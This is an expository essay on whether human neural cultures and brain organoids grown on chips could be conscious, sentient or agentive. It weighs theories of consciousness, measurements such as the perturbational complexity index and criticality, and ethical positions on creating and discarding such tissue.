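The John Templeton Foundation lists a project that will use human brain organoids to test competing theories of consciousness. Such work could show whether a mechanism described by a theory occurs in an organoid, but showing that the mechanism is accompanied by experience would be much harder.

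The theories have to cover two rather different kinds of tissue, flat cultures and organoids. A flat culture on a CL1 has up to 800,000 neurons, wired largely at random. Larger organoids can contain tens of millions, according to *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023), although Nestor and Wilson give a figure of only 100,000 to 200,000. Some organoids model one brain region, while others grow several in haphazard positions. Researchers can also fuse separate organoids into an assembloid.

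### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. He started from features he thought every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and worked out what a physical system would need in order to have them. Mainly, its parts must affect one another so that the whole does something the parts would not do separately. The quantity Φ (phi) measures this. To calculate it, one divides the system in two at its weakest point and works out how much influence passes between the two parts.

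Take two switches, A and B, each of which copies the other's last state. In the 2004 version of the theory, one sets A at random and counts how many bits of information reach B, then does the same in the other direction:

Φ = (A to B) + (B to A) = 1 + 1 = 2 bits

If two such pairs have no wires between them, each pair still has a Φ of 2 bits. The group of four has a Φ of zero, because its weakest cut runs between the pairs and nothing crosses it.

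Under integrated information theory, a system is conscious only if its Φ is a maximum, so a group of neurons with a Φ above zero does not count if it belongs to a larger group with a higher Φ. In current versions of the theory, it also does not count if it contains a smaller group with a higher Φ.

Neurons in a flat culture connect in loops, so some group of them almost certainly has a Φ above zero. Nobody knows how large the group with the highest Φ would be. It might be the whole layer, or the culture might divide into thousands of small clusters. In that case, integrated information theory would imply many minimal experiences but none belonging to the whole culture. A larger organoid could have a higher Φ if its neurons were densely connected in both directions. Owen and colleagues stress that the arrangement matters more than the number of cells.

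The theory counts so many things as conscious that a positive result for neurons on a chip would tell us little. Owen and colleagues note that it allows minimal consciousness in a photodiode, a simple light sensor. They add that its supporters may have to accept that kidney organoids are conscious unless they can show that only neurons produce the necessary maximum. The theory's condition for pain is stricter, since the tissue's causal structure would have to resemble the one that corresponds to pain in a human brain.

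### The claim about DishBrain

Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, applied the 2004 version of the theory to DishBrain and found signs of consciousness. They argue that a system is conscious if its Φ is above zero. They conclude that the culture integrated information, and so had a Φ above zero, because its neurons fired, responded to the game and improved. They did not calculate Φ, but write that a value "plainly different from 0" follows from the firing rate.

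In integrated information theory, neurons that fire rapidly and follow the ball closely do not necessarily have a high Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness. Two unconnected neurons, each on its own electrode, could do both, but the pair would have a Φ of zero. Learning is no better as evidence. For a task of limited length, a network with loops can always be replaced by a larger network without loops that gives the same outputs but, in current versions of the theory, has a Φ of zero. The neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and his colleagues have used this "unfolding argument" to claim that the theory is either false or untestable.

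The culture probably did have some Φ, because its neurons were connected in loops. The same would be true of any neural culture, including one that had never received a pulse, so the Pong results are not further evidence of Φ.

Montoya and Montoya also quote the rule about maxima without applying it. They treat the sensory and motor areas as parts that each have their own Φ, inside a culture that integrates them. But the experimenters defined those areas in software, and redrawing them would have changed how the paddle moved without changing any connections between cells. Applying the rule requires finding the real boundaries in the network, and Montoya and Montoya had no data on those.

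Tononi's early work placed consciousness in a network joining the cortex to the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Montoya and Montoya acknowledge that this would exclude a single cortical area, yet they apply the early theory to a layer of cortical neurons. They also claim a "high" Φ because denser sensory input led to better play, but almost any system that uses its input could do better with denser input.

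A real calculation was never feasible because there are too many ways to cut the system in two. A system of n parts can be cut in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 for 10 parts, about 600 million billion for 60 electrodes, and a number with about 240,000 digits for 800,000 neurons. It is reasonable to say that a culture probably meets a very low threshold if the theory is right. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025), a review of the field, goes further and says that organoids "qualify as being at least somewhat conscious" under the theory, although no one has done the calculation.

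### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In his account, many specialised systems in the brain work unconsciously and compete for access to a workspace with limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts the information that enters it to all the other systems, which can use it for memory, speech, planning and movement. Information is conscious when it is available in this way. In the neural version of the theory, long-range neurons in the cortex carry the broadcast once activity passes a threshold.

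A flat culture has no specialised systems to send information to a workspace or receive it. Montoya and Montoya suggest that DishBrain had minimal forms of attention and motor control, but they find no long-term memory and nothing that assigns value. Even the motor control is doubtful, since software counted the spikes and moved the paddle. Bursts of activity spread across whole cultures, but spreading activity alone is not a broadcast. Epileptic seizures also spread widely, and Croxford and Bayne point out that scientists do not generally think such brain states support consciousness.

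The same point counts against the suggestion in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that organoids with several regions already have, to some extent, the large-scale signalling this theory requires. They may have it, but synchronised activity alone is poor evidence of it. Researchers would have to show that one region sends information that several others use in different ways. Owen and colleagues explain that this is difficult because an organoid has no behaviour to compare with its activity. Scientists know that Broca's area is specialised for speech, for example, because it is active when people speak.

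An assembloid, which is made of joined organoids, is a better candidate. *‘Consciousnessoids’*, an article on using organoids to study consciousness, proposes joining them to reproduce the long-distance connections that the theory requires. Size may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Owen and colleagues note that a system of just several units might implement a workspace. If so, a computer, or a structure much smaller than a CL1 culture, could qualify with the right organisation.

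### Recurrent processing and higher-order theories

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is mainly about vision. When someone looks at a scene, activity first sweeps forward from early visual areas to later ones. Lamme thinks this stage is unconscious and that experience begins when later areas send signals back, which helps combine features such as colour and shape into one object.

A flat culture has plenty of loops between neurons but no earlier and later areas. Montoya and Montoya say DishBrain shows only something like the forward sweep. Lamme's evidence comes from the visual systems of humans and monkeys and does not support relaxing the theory to count any loop. The tasks also gave the cultures little to combine. In the navigation study, the input was one number. In Pong, the experimenters had already combined the ball's height and distance by sending both as pulses on the same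 electrode. A larger organoid with several layered regions could come closer to the anatomy the theory requires, but without sensory input it would have no scene to process.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. Someone consciously sees red because another process in the brain registers that they are seeing red. Many supporters connect this process with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

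These theories provide the clearest case against consciousness in a flat culture. The culture needs a link between pulses and moves to steer, but nothing in the published experiments suggests that it also keeps track of its own states. An organoid might not do this either, even if it contains prefrontal-type cells. Wood and colleagues report that current organoids have prefrontal markers, but only in scattered cells that lack the layered structure of those regions. Montoya and Montoya agree that self-awareness in a culture would be "a stretch", although they do not rule out a simpler form of consciousness.

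### A body and a life to regulate

Croxford and Bayne think that theorists who disagree about much else should accept two constraints. The first is that only a brain with a history of having a body and interacting with the world has a genuine chance of being conscious. Their main evidence is that bodies and surroundings shape developing brains. For example, people born with cataracts in both eyes who have surgery after the age of ten have lasting difficulty seeing shapes, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults see normally again as soon as surgeons remove them.

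The second constraint is that only systems that represent things can be conscious. Seaweed on a beach might happen to form the letters "dragon", but they aren't a word unless some system treats them as one. Similarly, neural activity represents something only if another process uses it as a representation. Croxford and Bayne doubt that an isolated organoid has any such process. Together, the two constraints make a good case against consciousness in isolated organoids, although Croxford and Bayne accept that supporters of integrated information theory could reject the first.

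Croxford and Bayne exclude organoids joined to computers or robots, so their argument does not directly cover the CL1. A culture in a closed loop receives signals about an environment and acts on that environment. If one group of neurons learns to use another group's activity to steer, there is some reason to think that the activity represents the ball or the food. But representation is only a minimum condition for consciousness, and Croxford and Bayne say that laptops and self-driving cars clearly represent things too.

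The cultures do much worse on the history of embodiment. The human neurons in the Pong and navigation experiments grew for at least two months before testing, so they had formed their networks before they had anything to sense or control, rather like a visual system that gets its first clear input at the age of ten. A culture that developed entirely in a closed loop would be harder to dismiss. *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2024) likewise predicts that the question of consciousness will arise as organoids gain closed loops and interact with the world.

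Wood and colleagues reject the idea that missing input is a fundamental barrier. They argue that heart organoids start beating when they mature, so sceptics should explain why consciousness alone would not appear as brain organoids mature. The comparison is not very convincing, because a single heart cell can beat in a dish and there is no similar reason to think a single neuron has a small amount of experience. But they are right that nobody has proved a body is necessary for consciousness. Their argument is explicitly about organoids with several regions, so it gives little support to claims about flat cultures.

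Other theories connect feeling with staying alive. According to Mark Solms, who developed his account partly with Friston, an organism feels unpleasure when it moves away from a state it needs to maintain, such as a safe temperature, and pleasure when it returns. Milford and colleagues chose this theory for DishBrain because both the theory and the Pong experiment draw on the free energy principle. If prediction errors feel bad, the random pulses after a miss might have been unpleasant.

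They conclude that a million neurons are probably too few for experience, but that larger systems might have it. The number alone is not a strong reason to doubt experience, since a fruit fly's brain has only about 140,000 neurons and some biologists take seriously the possibility that insects feel.

A better reason for doubt is that the culture was not regulating anything it needed. Milford and colleagues count the electrical feedback as information about the culture's internal state, but the pulses came from outside, through the same electrodes that carried signals about the ball's position. Missing the ball did not make the cells colder or hungrier, and reaching the "food" in the navigation study provided no nutrients. Technicians and incubators kept the cells alive regardless of how well they played. A larger organoid in an incubator has the same limitation.

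Milford and colleagues also consider the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a model of itself as the subject of its experience, have preferences that events can frustrate, and be unable to distance itself from the bad state. Milford and colleagues think it is at least worth considering whether DishBrain has a rudimentary self-model, because self-models seem to help organisms adapt. But many systems adapt without one, and steering a paddle does not require one. Milford and colleagues find no clear evidence of suffering.

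The temporal circuit hypothesis, which Owen and colleagues also discuss, sets another demanding condition. In conscious people, activity moves back and forth between a brain network for inward thought and one for attention to the surroundings. A flat culture has neither network. Owen and colleagues say one would first have to establish whether an organoid has a self at all.

### Why the material matters

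Functionalists think that consciousness depends on what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. Biological naturalists think that it depends on biology, so ordinary computer chips will never be enough. For them, a culture of human neurons is a better candidate than any software because it is biological. But being made of living human cells does not make the culture a good candidate, since the same is true of a kidney organoid.

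In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological naturalism into two types. In Type A views, living tissue matters for consciousness because of what it is, even if a machine could process information in exactly the same way. In Type B views, it matters because it can process information in ways that machines cannot.

They argue that no experiment could support Type A. Suppose surgeons replace part of a patient's brain with a chip that does the same processing. The patient behaves as before and still reports being conscious. A Type A theorist could say that the experience has changed or gone, but no observation would count for or against that claim. Likewise, if a neural culture is conscious because of its material alone, nothing it does or fails to do could confirm that.

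Type B can be tested, provided its supporters name a feature that is both unique to biology and necessary for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig discuss several candidates, and cultured neurons have some of them only in part:

- **Continuous change.** Neurons can fire at any moment, while digital computers work in discrete steps. A culture has this feature. But computer models of the weather also work in steps and still capture how hurricanes form, so someone would have to show why the difference matters for consciousness.
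- **The way neurons combine signals in their dendrites**, the branches that receive input. Experiments have linked this to consciousness. Cultured neurons have dendrites, but nobody has shown that a machine could not do the same job.
- **Self-maintenance.** Living things continually rebuild themselves. Each cell in a culture does this, but the culture as a whole depends on pumps and people to feed it and remove its waste.

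Functionalists don't treat being alive as evidence that the cells are conscious, and they count the cells' small range of behavior as evidence against it. The cultures in the navigation study only had to choose between three moves. Much ordinary software does far more, so a functionalist would usually consider it a stronger candidate for consciousness.

Klatzmann and Doerig point out that both positions would be true if consciousness required certain kinds of processing and only living tissue could carry them out. A culture would then be made of the right material, but no one has shown that it does the required processing.

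### Linked units and simulated bodies

The theories disagree about whether it matters if researchers link cultures, as in HIVE, or give them simulated bodies.

| Theory | Linking cultures through software | Adding a simulated body |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Little change, because few signals cross between units | No direct change, though training might alter the cells' connections |
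| Global workspace | Could matter a great deal if specialised units shared one signal | Supplies information to share and actions to control |
| Recurrent processing | Could matter if later units sent signals back to earlier ones | Could supply several features to combine |
| Higher-order | Matters only if the system came to represent its own states | Little change unless the system modelled itself |
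| History of embodiment | Little change | Could matter, especially if it began while the tissue was growing |
| Regulation of life | Little change | Little change unless the culture's survival depended on its actions |

Under integrated information theory, the cables between HIVE's units are very weak connections. Signals between units pass through a few dozen electrodes, while the neurons inside each unit may share millions of connections. The system would be easiest to divide between the units, so HIVE would probably count as at least 15 separate systems. Tissue that is joined directly could instead form a single system. Owen and colleagues consider a human organoid implanted in a mouse's brain. If the organoid became part of the network with the highest Φ, it would contribute to the mouse's experience and have none of its own.

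The design of the links matters more under global workspace theory. HIVE already has some specialisation when groups of units handle separate parts of a task. If software chose one group's signal and sent it to every unit, and the units used it in different ways, the system would start to resemble a workspace. A functionalist would reach the same verdict on whether the system was conscious if every culture were replaced with a program that did the same job. A biological naturalist would object that the software doing the broadcasting was not alive.

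A simulated body raises a similar disagreement. It could give a culture a long history of sensing and acting, which might satisfy Croxford and Bayne's first constraint if simulated surroundings count as a world. On a theory that ties feeling to the regulation of life, simulated hunger would be just another pattern of pulses. If the pump that feeds the cells were controlled by their success in the game, the culture's survival would depend on what it did, which would come much closer to what that theory requires.

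## Measurements that might detect agency or feeling

A neural culture cannot report any experience, but researchers can record its activity when it receives no input, deliver a pulse and record the response, and repeat the pulse after training to see whether the response has changed. They can also identify the types of cell and trace their connections. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* warns that what these measurements mean depends partly on which theory of consciousness one accepts.

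Agency is easier to detect than feeling because, on some definitions, it depends on how a system handles information, which researchers can observe from outside.

### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency. The best poker player can lose because of bad cards, and a simple device can look purposeful. They propose examining how a system turns input into output, and whether that process changes.

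Class I systems react and have no memory:

R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t)

Here I(t) is the input at time t, R(t) is the output and ε(t) is random noise. The system multiplies its input by the gain α(t), which may drift over time but is not affected by the input. Anyone who knows the gain can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise.

Class II systems apply a fixed rule, T, that transforms the input in a way nobody can fully reverse:

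R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

They can also remember past inputs, but they always combine the memory with new input in the same way.

Class III systems change their own rule through their activity, which takes two equations:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

After each output, the procedure G produces a new rule from the old rule and the output.

The team illustrated the classes with simulations of a thermostat and two memristors. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the past voltage or current through it. When the team applied a repeating wave to the ordinary memristor, a plot of its output against its input retraced the same loop, which indicates memory with a fixed rule (Class II). For the second version, they added slow adjustments to the device's sensitivity, based on averages of its past activity. The loop drifted, so they put this version in Class III.

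The paper does not include a test of a neural culture, but it lists models of biological neural networks as Class III. A real culture almost certainly belongs there too because of its plasticity, even before anyone trains it to play a game.

Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. Both belong in Class II by their equations, because the input cannot be recovered from the output. If the heating is on, one can infer that the room is too cold but not its exact temperature. The simulated thermostat is an amplifier that switches between two gains on a timer, whatever the input.

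The boundary between Classes II and III has a deeper problem. An ordinary memristor's response to a given voltage also changes with its history. The team keeps it in Class II because fixed equations govern the change, but fixed equations also govern the adaptive memristor's slow adjustments. Whether a changing quantity belongs to the system's memory or to its rule seems to depend on how the researcher writes the model. Memory usually changes faster than the rule, but that is a difference of degree.

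### How many programs would pass

An automatic volume control can meet the definition of Class III, though hardly anyone would call it an agent. Suppose it starts by multiplying each sound by a gain of 2, aims for an output of 4 and corrects the gain by a tenth of any error. An input of 3 gives an output of 6, which is 2 too loud, so the gain falls to 1.8. The next input of 3 gives 5.4. The circuit meets the definition if it also caps its output, so that very loud sounds all come out the same.

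Most programs that keep learning while they run would also pass, including the DQN in the navigation study, a spam filter that updates itself after each message, and the program at Santa Cruz that chose the training bursts for the organoids.

| System | What its history changes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resistor | Nothing | I |
| Memristor | Its resistance | II |
| DQN with frozen weights | Nothing | II |
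| Adaptive memristor | Its resistance and its sensitivity | III |
| DQN during training | Its weights | III |
| Neural culture | The strength of its connections | III |

Kagan and colleagues also put recurrent neural networks, which take their own earlier activity as input, in Class III. But with frozen weights, such a network has a changing memory and a fixed rule, which is how they describe Class II.

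Class III is too broad to serve as a test for agency, but they say explicitly that it is only a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. They also say it does not confer moral status, which in their view requires conscious agency. Class III status is no evidence of feeling. Failing the test could still be informative, because if a culture's responses stayed the same throughout a session of Doom while the score improved, the learning must have happened in the decoder.

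The team's test fits a straight line to short, overlapping stretches of input and output, and checks whether the slope and baseline change. In a culture of living cells, both would drift anyway as the cells aged or the fluid cooled, and even a Class I system may drift for outside reasons. Researchers would have to show that the culture's own firing caused the change, perhaps by blocking spikes with a drug in half of the cultures for an hour and comparing them with the rest.

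### The complexity of the response to a pulse

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) has the best record in human patients of any candidate marker of consciousness. To compute it, researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response with electrodes on the scalp. They repeat the pulse many times, estimate which parts of the cortex responded, and keep only activity that clearly exceeds the background. This produces a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each part of the cortex and a column for each moment.

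A compression method called Lempel-Ziv then counts the distinct pieces needed to build the table. A string of 16 zeros takes two pieces, and 0101010101010101 takes three. The irregular string 0001101001000101 takes six. The index is:

PCI = C × log₂ L / (L × H)

C is the number of pieces and L is the number of entries in the table. H is the entropy of the mix of ones and zeros, calculated with the same formula as in the Pong study. Dividing by H corrects for tables that compress well only because they contain few ones. The index is low if the response stays near the pulse or, as *‘Consciousnessoids’* explains, if it spreads widely but every area reacts in the same way. A high value requires many areas to respond differently.

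Researchers validated the index on people whose state of consciousness they could judge in other ways. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) lists healthy people who were awake, asleep or dreaming, people under one of three anaesthetics, and patients who had come out of a coma with varying degrees of awareness. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives values of 0.19 to 0.31 for the vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for the minimally conscious state. The index also drops sharply in rats under anaesthesia, according to *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*.

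Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, adapted the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to nine flat cultures of rat neurons on 60-electrode arrays. They delivered 120 pulses at each of two sites, added carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the brain's arousal signals, and repeated the pulses. The drug broke up the slow, synchronised bursts that make an untreated culture resemble a sleeping brain. The complexity of spontaneous activity rose by about 130 per cent, but PCI rose by only 22 per cent. When the team excluded one unusual culture, the rise in PCI was 11 per cent and no longer statistically significant. PCI rises by about 80 per cent in slices of cortex given similar drugs, and by about 100 per cent when people go from dreamless sleep to waking. The team suspects that randomly wired cultures lack the feedback loops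 and other connections that a complex response needs.

In one culture, PCI rose from 0.22 to 0.35. On the scale used for patients, that would be a move from the vegetative to the minimally conscious range. Colombi and colleagues reject such comparisons, partly because the values come from different techniques at different scales. Their electrodes covered a square less than 1.5 millimetres across, while the human index covers much of the cortex. PCI also depends on the kind of signal. When they used slow voltage changes instead of spikes, the average rose only from 0.207 to 0.214.

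The only evidence from organoids is indirect. Nadimi and colleagues found that a pulse made the whole responding network fire almost at once, with no measurable outward spread. They did not compute PCI, but a response that uniform would probably compress well and give a low value.

Even a high value would be hard to interpret. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which slices of cortex in a dish switch between sleep-like and awake-like activity, and the index rises and falls accordingly. It does the same in computer models that represent each brain region with a few equations. Few people would say that the slice wakes up or that the model is conscious. The index seems to track a change in how cortical circuits respond, and in a whole human brain that change accompanies consciousness.

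Kagan and colleagues also object that a device could produce a complex response by emitting random activity whenever a pulse arrived. Averaging over many pulses would remove most activity that differed every time, but a chip that replayed the same stored, irregular pattern after each pulse would still score highly. This is a problem for *Beyond mimicry*, which proposes extending the index to organoids, brain-inspired chips and ordinary software, for instance by flipping bits in a processor. The paper would treat organised complexity that grows with the demands of a task as "clear evidence of consciousness-related processing". That assumes the link between complexity and consciousness found in human brains also holds in systems where nobody has been able to check it.

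### Brain-like rhythms

Researchers measure rhythms by splitting a voltage recording into frequencies and calculating the strength of each. In people, slow waves dominate in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, while waking activity is faster and less synchronised. A 2019 study found that the rhythms of human cortical organoids grew more complex over several months, as Olena reported in The Scientist. A later review, *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*, describes the activity of six-month-old organoids as similar to that of mid-to-late-stage fetuses.

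The resemblance is limited to features of the electrical signal. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) say in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* that current organoids do not mature beyond the equivalent of parts of an early prenatal brain. Both descriptions can be true if tissue can produce a fetus-like rhythm without fetus-like anatomy. The comparison would be evidence of consciousness only if fetuses of that age were conscious, which is disputed.

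Rhythms also need very little circuitry. A slice of cortex cut off from the rest of the brain generates slow waves by itself. A team at UC Santa Cruz (2025) found structured patterns of firing in organoids that had never received sensory input, and interprets them as an early framework that the brain builds before experience shapes it. So organised activity can appear even when the tissue has nothing to perceive.

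### Activity near the boundary between order and disorder

In a network of neurons, one spike may set off others, which set off more. Researchers call such a cascade an avalanche. They estimate the branching ratio, σ, the average number of spikes that each spike triggers in the next time step. If σ is below 1, an avalanche that starts with one spike has an average total size of:

1 + σ + σ² + … = 1 / (1 − σ)

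If each spike triggers an average of σ further spikes, an avalanche that starts with one spike averages 10 spikes in total at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. At the critical point, σ = 1, avalanches come in all sizes, and theory suggests that the network is especially sensitive to its input. Above 1, activity tends to grow until something stops it.

*Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues, 2023) reports near-critical activity in Cortical Labs' cultures while they received signals from the simplified Pong game. Kagan told Neuroscience News, in *Neurons On Edge*, that reaching this state led to better performance. *Criticality emerges within coherent functional organization in human forebrain organoids* reports an average branching ratio of 1.099 in 45 organoids with no external input, slightly above the critical value of 1. At that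 rate one spike would become ten in about 24 steps, so something else, such as inhibition or fatigue, must end the avalanches.

Criticality has been validated less in humans than PCI has. The review by Destexhe and colleagues cites evidence that the healthy waking brain operates near a critical point and moves away from it during unconsciousness. But sandpiles and forest fires can also show critical behaviour. *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* notes that a slightly subcritical state may have advantages, so it isn't clear that a brain should operate exactly at the critical point. If near-critical activity did indicate consciousness, an organoid kept in an incubator all its life with no input would be as good a candidate as a culture playing Pong. It makes more sense to treat criticality as a sign that a network may process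 information well.

### Tissue with a pain pathway

PCI, rhythms and criticality are at best markers of consciousness in general. The sensory assembloid made by Ji-il Kim and colleagues in Sergiu Pasca's laboratory at Stanford bears more directly on sentience, because it includes the main route by which pain signals reach the brain. *By re-creating neural pathway in dish* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the team grew four human organoids to represent the skin's sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the part of the cortex that handles touch. The team placed the organoids in a row, and after about 100 days they had fused into a strand about a centimetre long with nearly 4 million cells.

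Waves of activity began to travel from the sensory end to the cortical end. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, triggered them immediately. The team altered Nav1.7, a protein in sensory neurons that affects how much pain people feel. With a variant that makes people hypersensitive to pain, the waves came more often. People without working Nav1.7 feel no pain, and when the team disabled it, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the coordinated waves vanished.

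The waves therefore changed in the direction expected from what people with these variants report. This is more closely linked to an unpleasant feeling than PCI, rhythms or criticality can be, but the reports come from people with complete nervous systems. *Cellular models of pain* notes that, according to the International Association for the Study of Pain, pain "cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons". For example, a surgical patient under general anaesthesia can have plenty of activity in those neurons and feel nothing.

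Pasca says that the assembloid feels no pain because it lacks brain regions that make pain unpleasant. Bannister, an outside expert, told The Scientist that it also lacks the descending pathway, through which the brain influences pain signals in the spinal cord. They are probably right, but they are reasoning from what is known about whole brains, and no one has tested their explanations with measurements on the assembloid. The tissue does include both thalamus and cortex, which are central to some theories of consciousness.

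The neurons in Cortical Labs' published experiments come from the cortex and hippocampus, and do not include the sensory neurons that detect injury. This is a modest reason to doubt that a pulse could cause pain, but it is not conclusive, because a stroke that damages the thalamus can cause severe pain without injury elsewhere in the body.

### A worked assessment

A hypothetical culture on a CL1 learns to find food in the simulated grid, while a yoked control does not improve. The culture's response to a test pulse also changes with training, unless a drug blocks its spikes. Its PCI is 0.35, and its branching ratio is close to 1. An assessor has to decide whether the culture has agency and whether it feels anything.

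The assessor could say with some confidence that the culture learns from the consequences of its own activity and is Class III. If agency requires only adaptive action toward a goal, the culture has a simple form of agency, but so does a small DQN that performs equally well. These results don't settle whether the culture has agency if that also requires a first-person perspective or a model of the world. A further experiment could block the culture's usual route to the food and test whether it uses what it has learned to find another route or has to start again.

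The PCI of 0.35 means that a pulse sets off a fairly varied response. It does not make the culture comparable to a minimally conscious patient. To interpret the score, the assessor would need to compare it with values from untrained cultures of the same age, measured with the same electrodes and settings, and from a simulated network that fires in a similar way. If these also scored about 0.35, the number would reflect how such networks respond in general. Giving the culture an anaesthetic would not help much. Its PCI would probably fall, but PCI also falls in models that imitate only the action of anaesthetics on receptors.

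The assessor also should not count complexity and criticality as two separate pieces of evidence. *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue* found that the complexity of a culture's activity peaks near the critical point. That study used a different measure of complexity, but a culture that does well on one of these markers may well do so on the other for the same reason.

How much a positive result means depends on how well the marker has been validated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assessor starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the culture is conscious. If the marker appears in 95 per cent of conscious systems and 5 per cent of unconscious ones, a positive result multiplies the odds by 95/5 = 19, and the chance rises to about 1.9 per cent. If it appears in 95 per cent of cultures whether or not they are conscious, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. Studies of patients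 can supply such percentages for human brains, but nobody has them for neurons on a chip, because nearly all the credible theories rest on data from adults who can report their experiences, as *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* correctly notes.

None of the results indicate whether any experience the culture had would be good or bad. The culture learned to avoid the random pulses, but a DQN also learns to avoid moves that lose points. A low PCI would not have settled whether the culture was conscious. A low value is informative in a patient because healthy people score higher when awake, but nobody has identified a conscious culture, so nobody knows what one would score. The assessor could report that the culture learns but could not give a defensible probability that it feels, and any decision about precautions would have to allow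 for that uncertainty.

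## Ethical arguments about creating, using and discarding neural cultures

Nobody can yet give a defensible probability that a neural culture feels anything, but people are already deciding how many to make, what to do to them and when to discard them. Some ethicists regard today's cultures as ordinary laboratory tissue. Others hold that a realistic possibility of feeling is enough to call for precautions, and a few would forbid building tools that might suffer. According to *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology* (2026), the prevailing view is that brain organoids are not yet conscious. Ethicists disagree mostly about what should happen as the tissue changes.

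### Cultures as laboratory tissue

Gaillard (2025), in *Bioengineering ethics for the age of microphysiological systems*, sets out the usual view of cells in a dish. Researchers must respect the donors' wishes, but they owe the cells nothing, because the value of a culture is "purely instrumental". When a laboratory has finished with a tumour model grown from a patient's cells, it discards the model like any other leftover from surgery. Applied to neural cultures, the argument has two premises:

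1. Something has moral status only if it is sentient.
2. There is no good evidence that today's neural cultures are sentient.

The conclusion that nobody owes the cultures anything also requires the assumption that a lack of evidence is reason enough to act as if they feel nothing. Birch (2024), a philosopher better known for urging caution, offers support for this assumption in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* He points out that neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortex for many years without anyone suggesting that the samples might suffer.

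He also draws on brain death. Once a patient's brainstem has irreversibly stopped working, doctors agree that the patient is no longer sentient. The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord and regulates sleeping and waking. Some theorists think that feeling arises in its upper part, the midbrain. Those who locate feeling in the cortex usually still think that the brainstem has to activate the cortex. The cultures in Cortical Labs' published experiments have no brainstem.

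This makes it reasonable to treat present cultures as tissue, but leaves open how to treat later ones. Gaillard accepts that nervous tissue able to feel pain would no longer be a mere tool. Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins, says in *Biocomputing* (2026) that the field is still very far from producing anything relevant to ethicists, although an ethicist attends all his laboratory's meetings.

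### Precaution before certainty

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. As *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* (2024) explains, the idea is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious damage. Without some threshold the principle is useless here, because nobody can be certain that a kidney organoid feels nothing either. Birch supplies a threshold with the concept of a sentience candidate. A system qualifies if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. His argument then runs:

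1. People ought not to cause needless suffering, whether deliberately or through negligence.
2. It is negligent to create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate.
3. So anyone who makes such decisions has to consider precautions and settle on a policy.

The conclusion is mild because it requires a decision about precautions, not a ban. People disagree more about which theories are realistic. Birch counts a range of views as realistic, from the view that sentience needs brain areas found only in primates to the view that a midbrain, or an insect's equivalent, is enough. He excludes the full version of integrated information theory as too speculative. Its supporters will object, but the theory implies that so many things are conscious that it does little to help decide which neural tissue to worry about.

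Under Birch's proposed "brainstem rule", an organoid is a sentience candidate, however small, if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Present CL1 cultures do not meet this condition. Birch offers it as one sufficient condition, so tissue that fails it could still qualify in some other way.

An artificial brainstem would also count, so the rule is more relevant to bio-digital systems than it first appears. A pump and some software could serve as the missing part. Drugs can already make the activity of a rat culture less sleep-like. A machine that gave such drugs in response to a culture's own activity, and so produced a regular cycle of sleep-like and waking-like states, would start to resemble what the rule describes. Engineers might want one just to make the cells perform more steadily.

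Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, draw the line by development instead. Until an organoid resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks, they would apply only the existing rules for human tissue. Beyond that point they would allow research if:

- the expected benefits justify the possible harm to the organoids;
- material that cannot feel would not do the job;
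- researchers use as few organoids as possible;
- the organoids have no greater capacity for suffering than the research needs;
- the design keeps harm to a minimum;
- no organoid suffers severely for a long time, unless some critically important purpose requires it.

Researchers would also have to screen organoids that might develop advanced mental abilities, and meet any needs that came with those abilities, perhaps including company. Koplin and Savulescu think overlooking a mind is worse than protecting tissue that has none.

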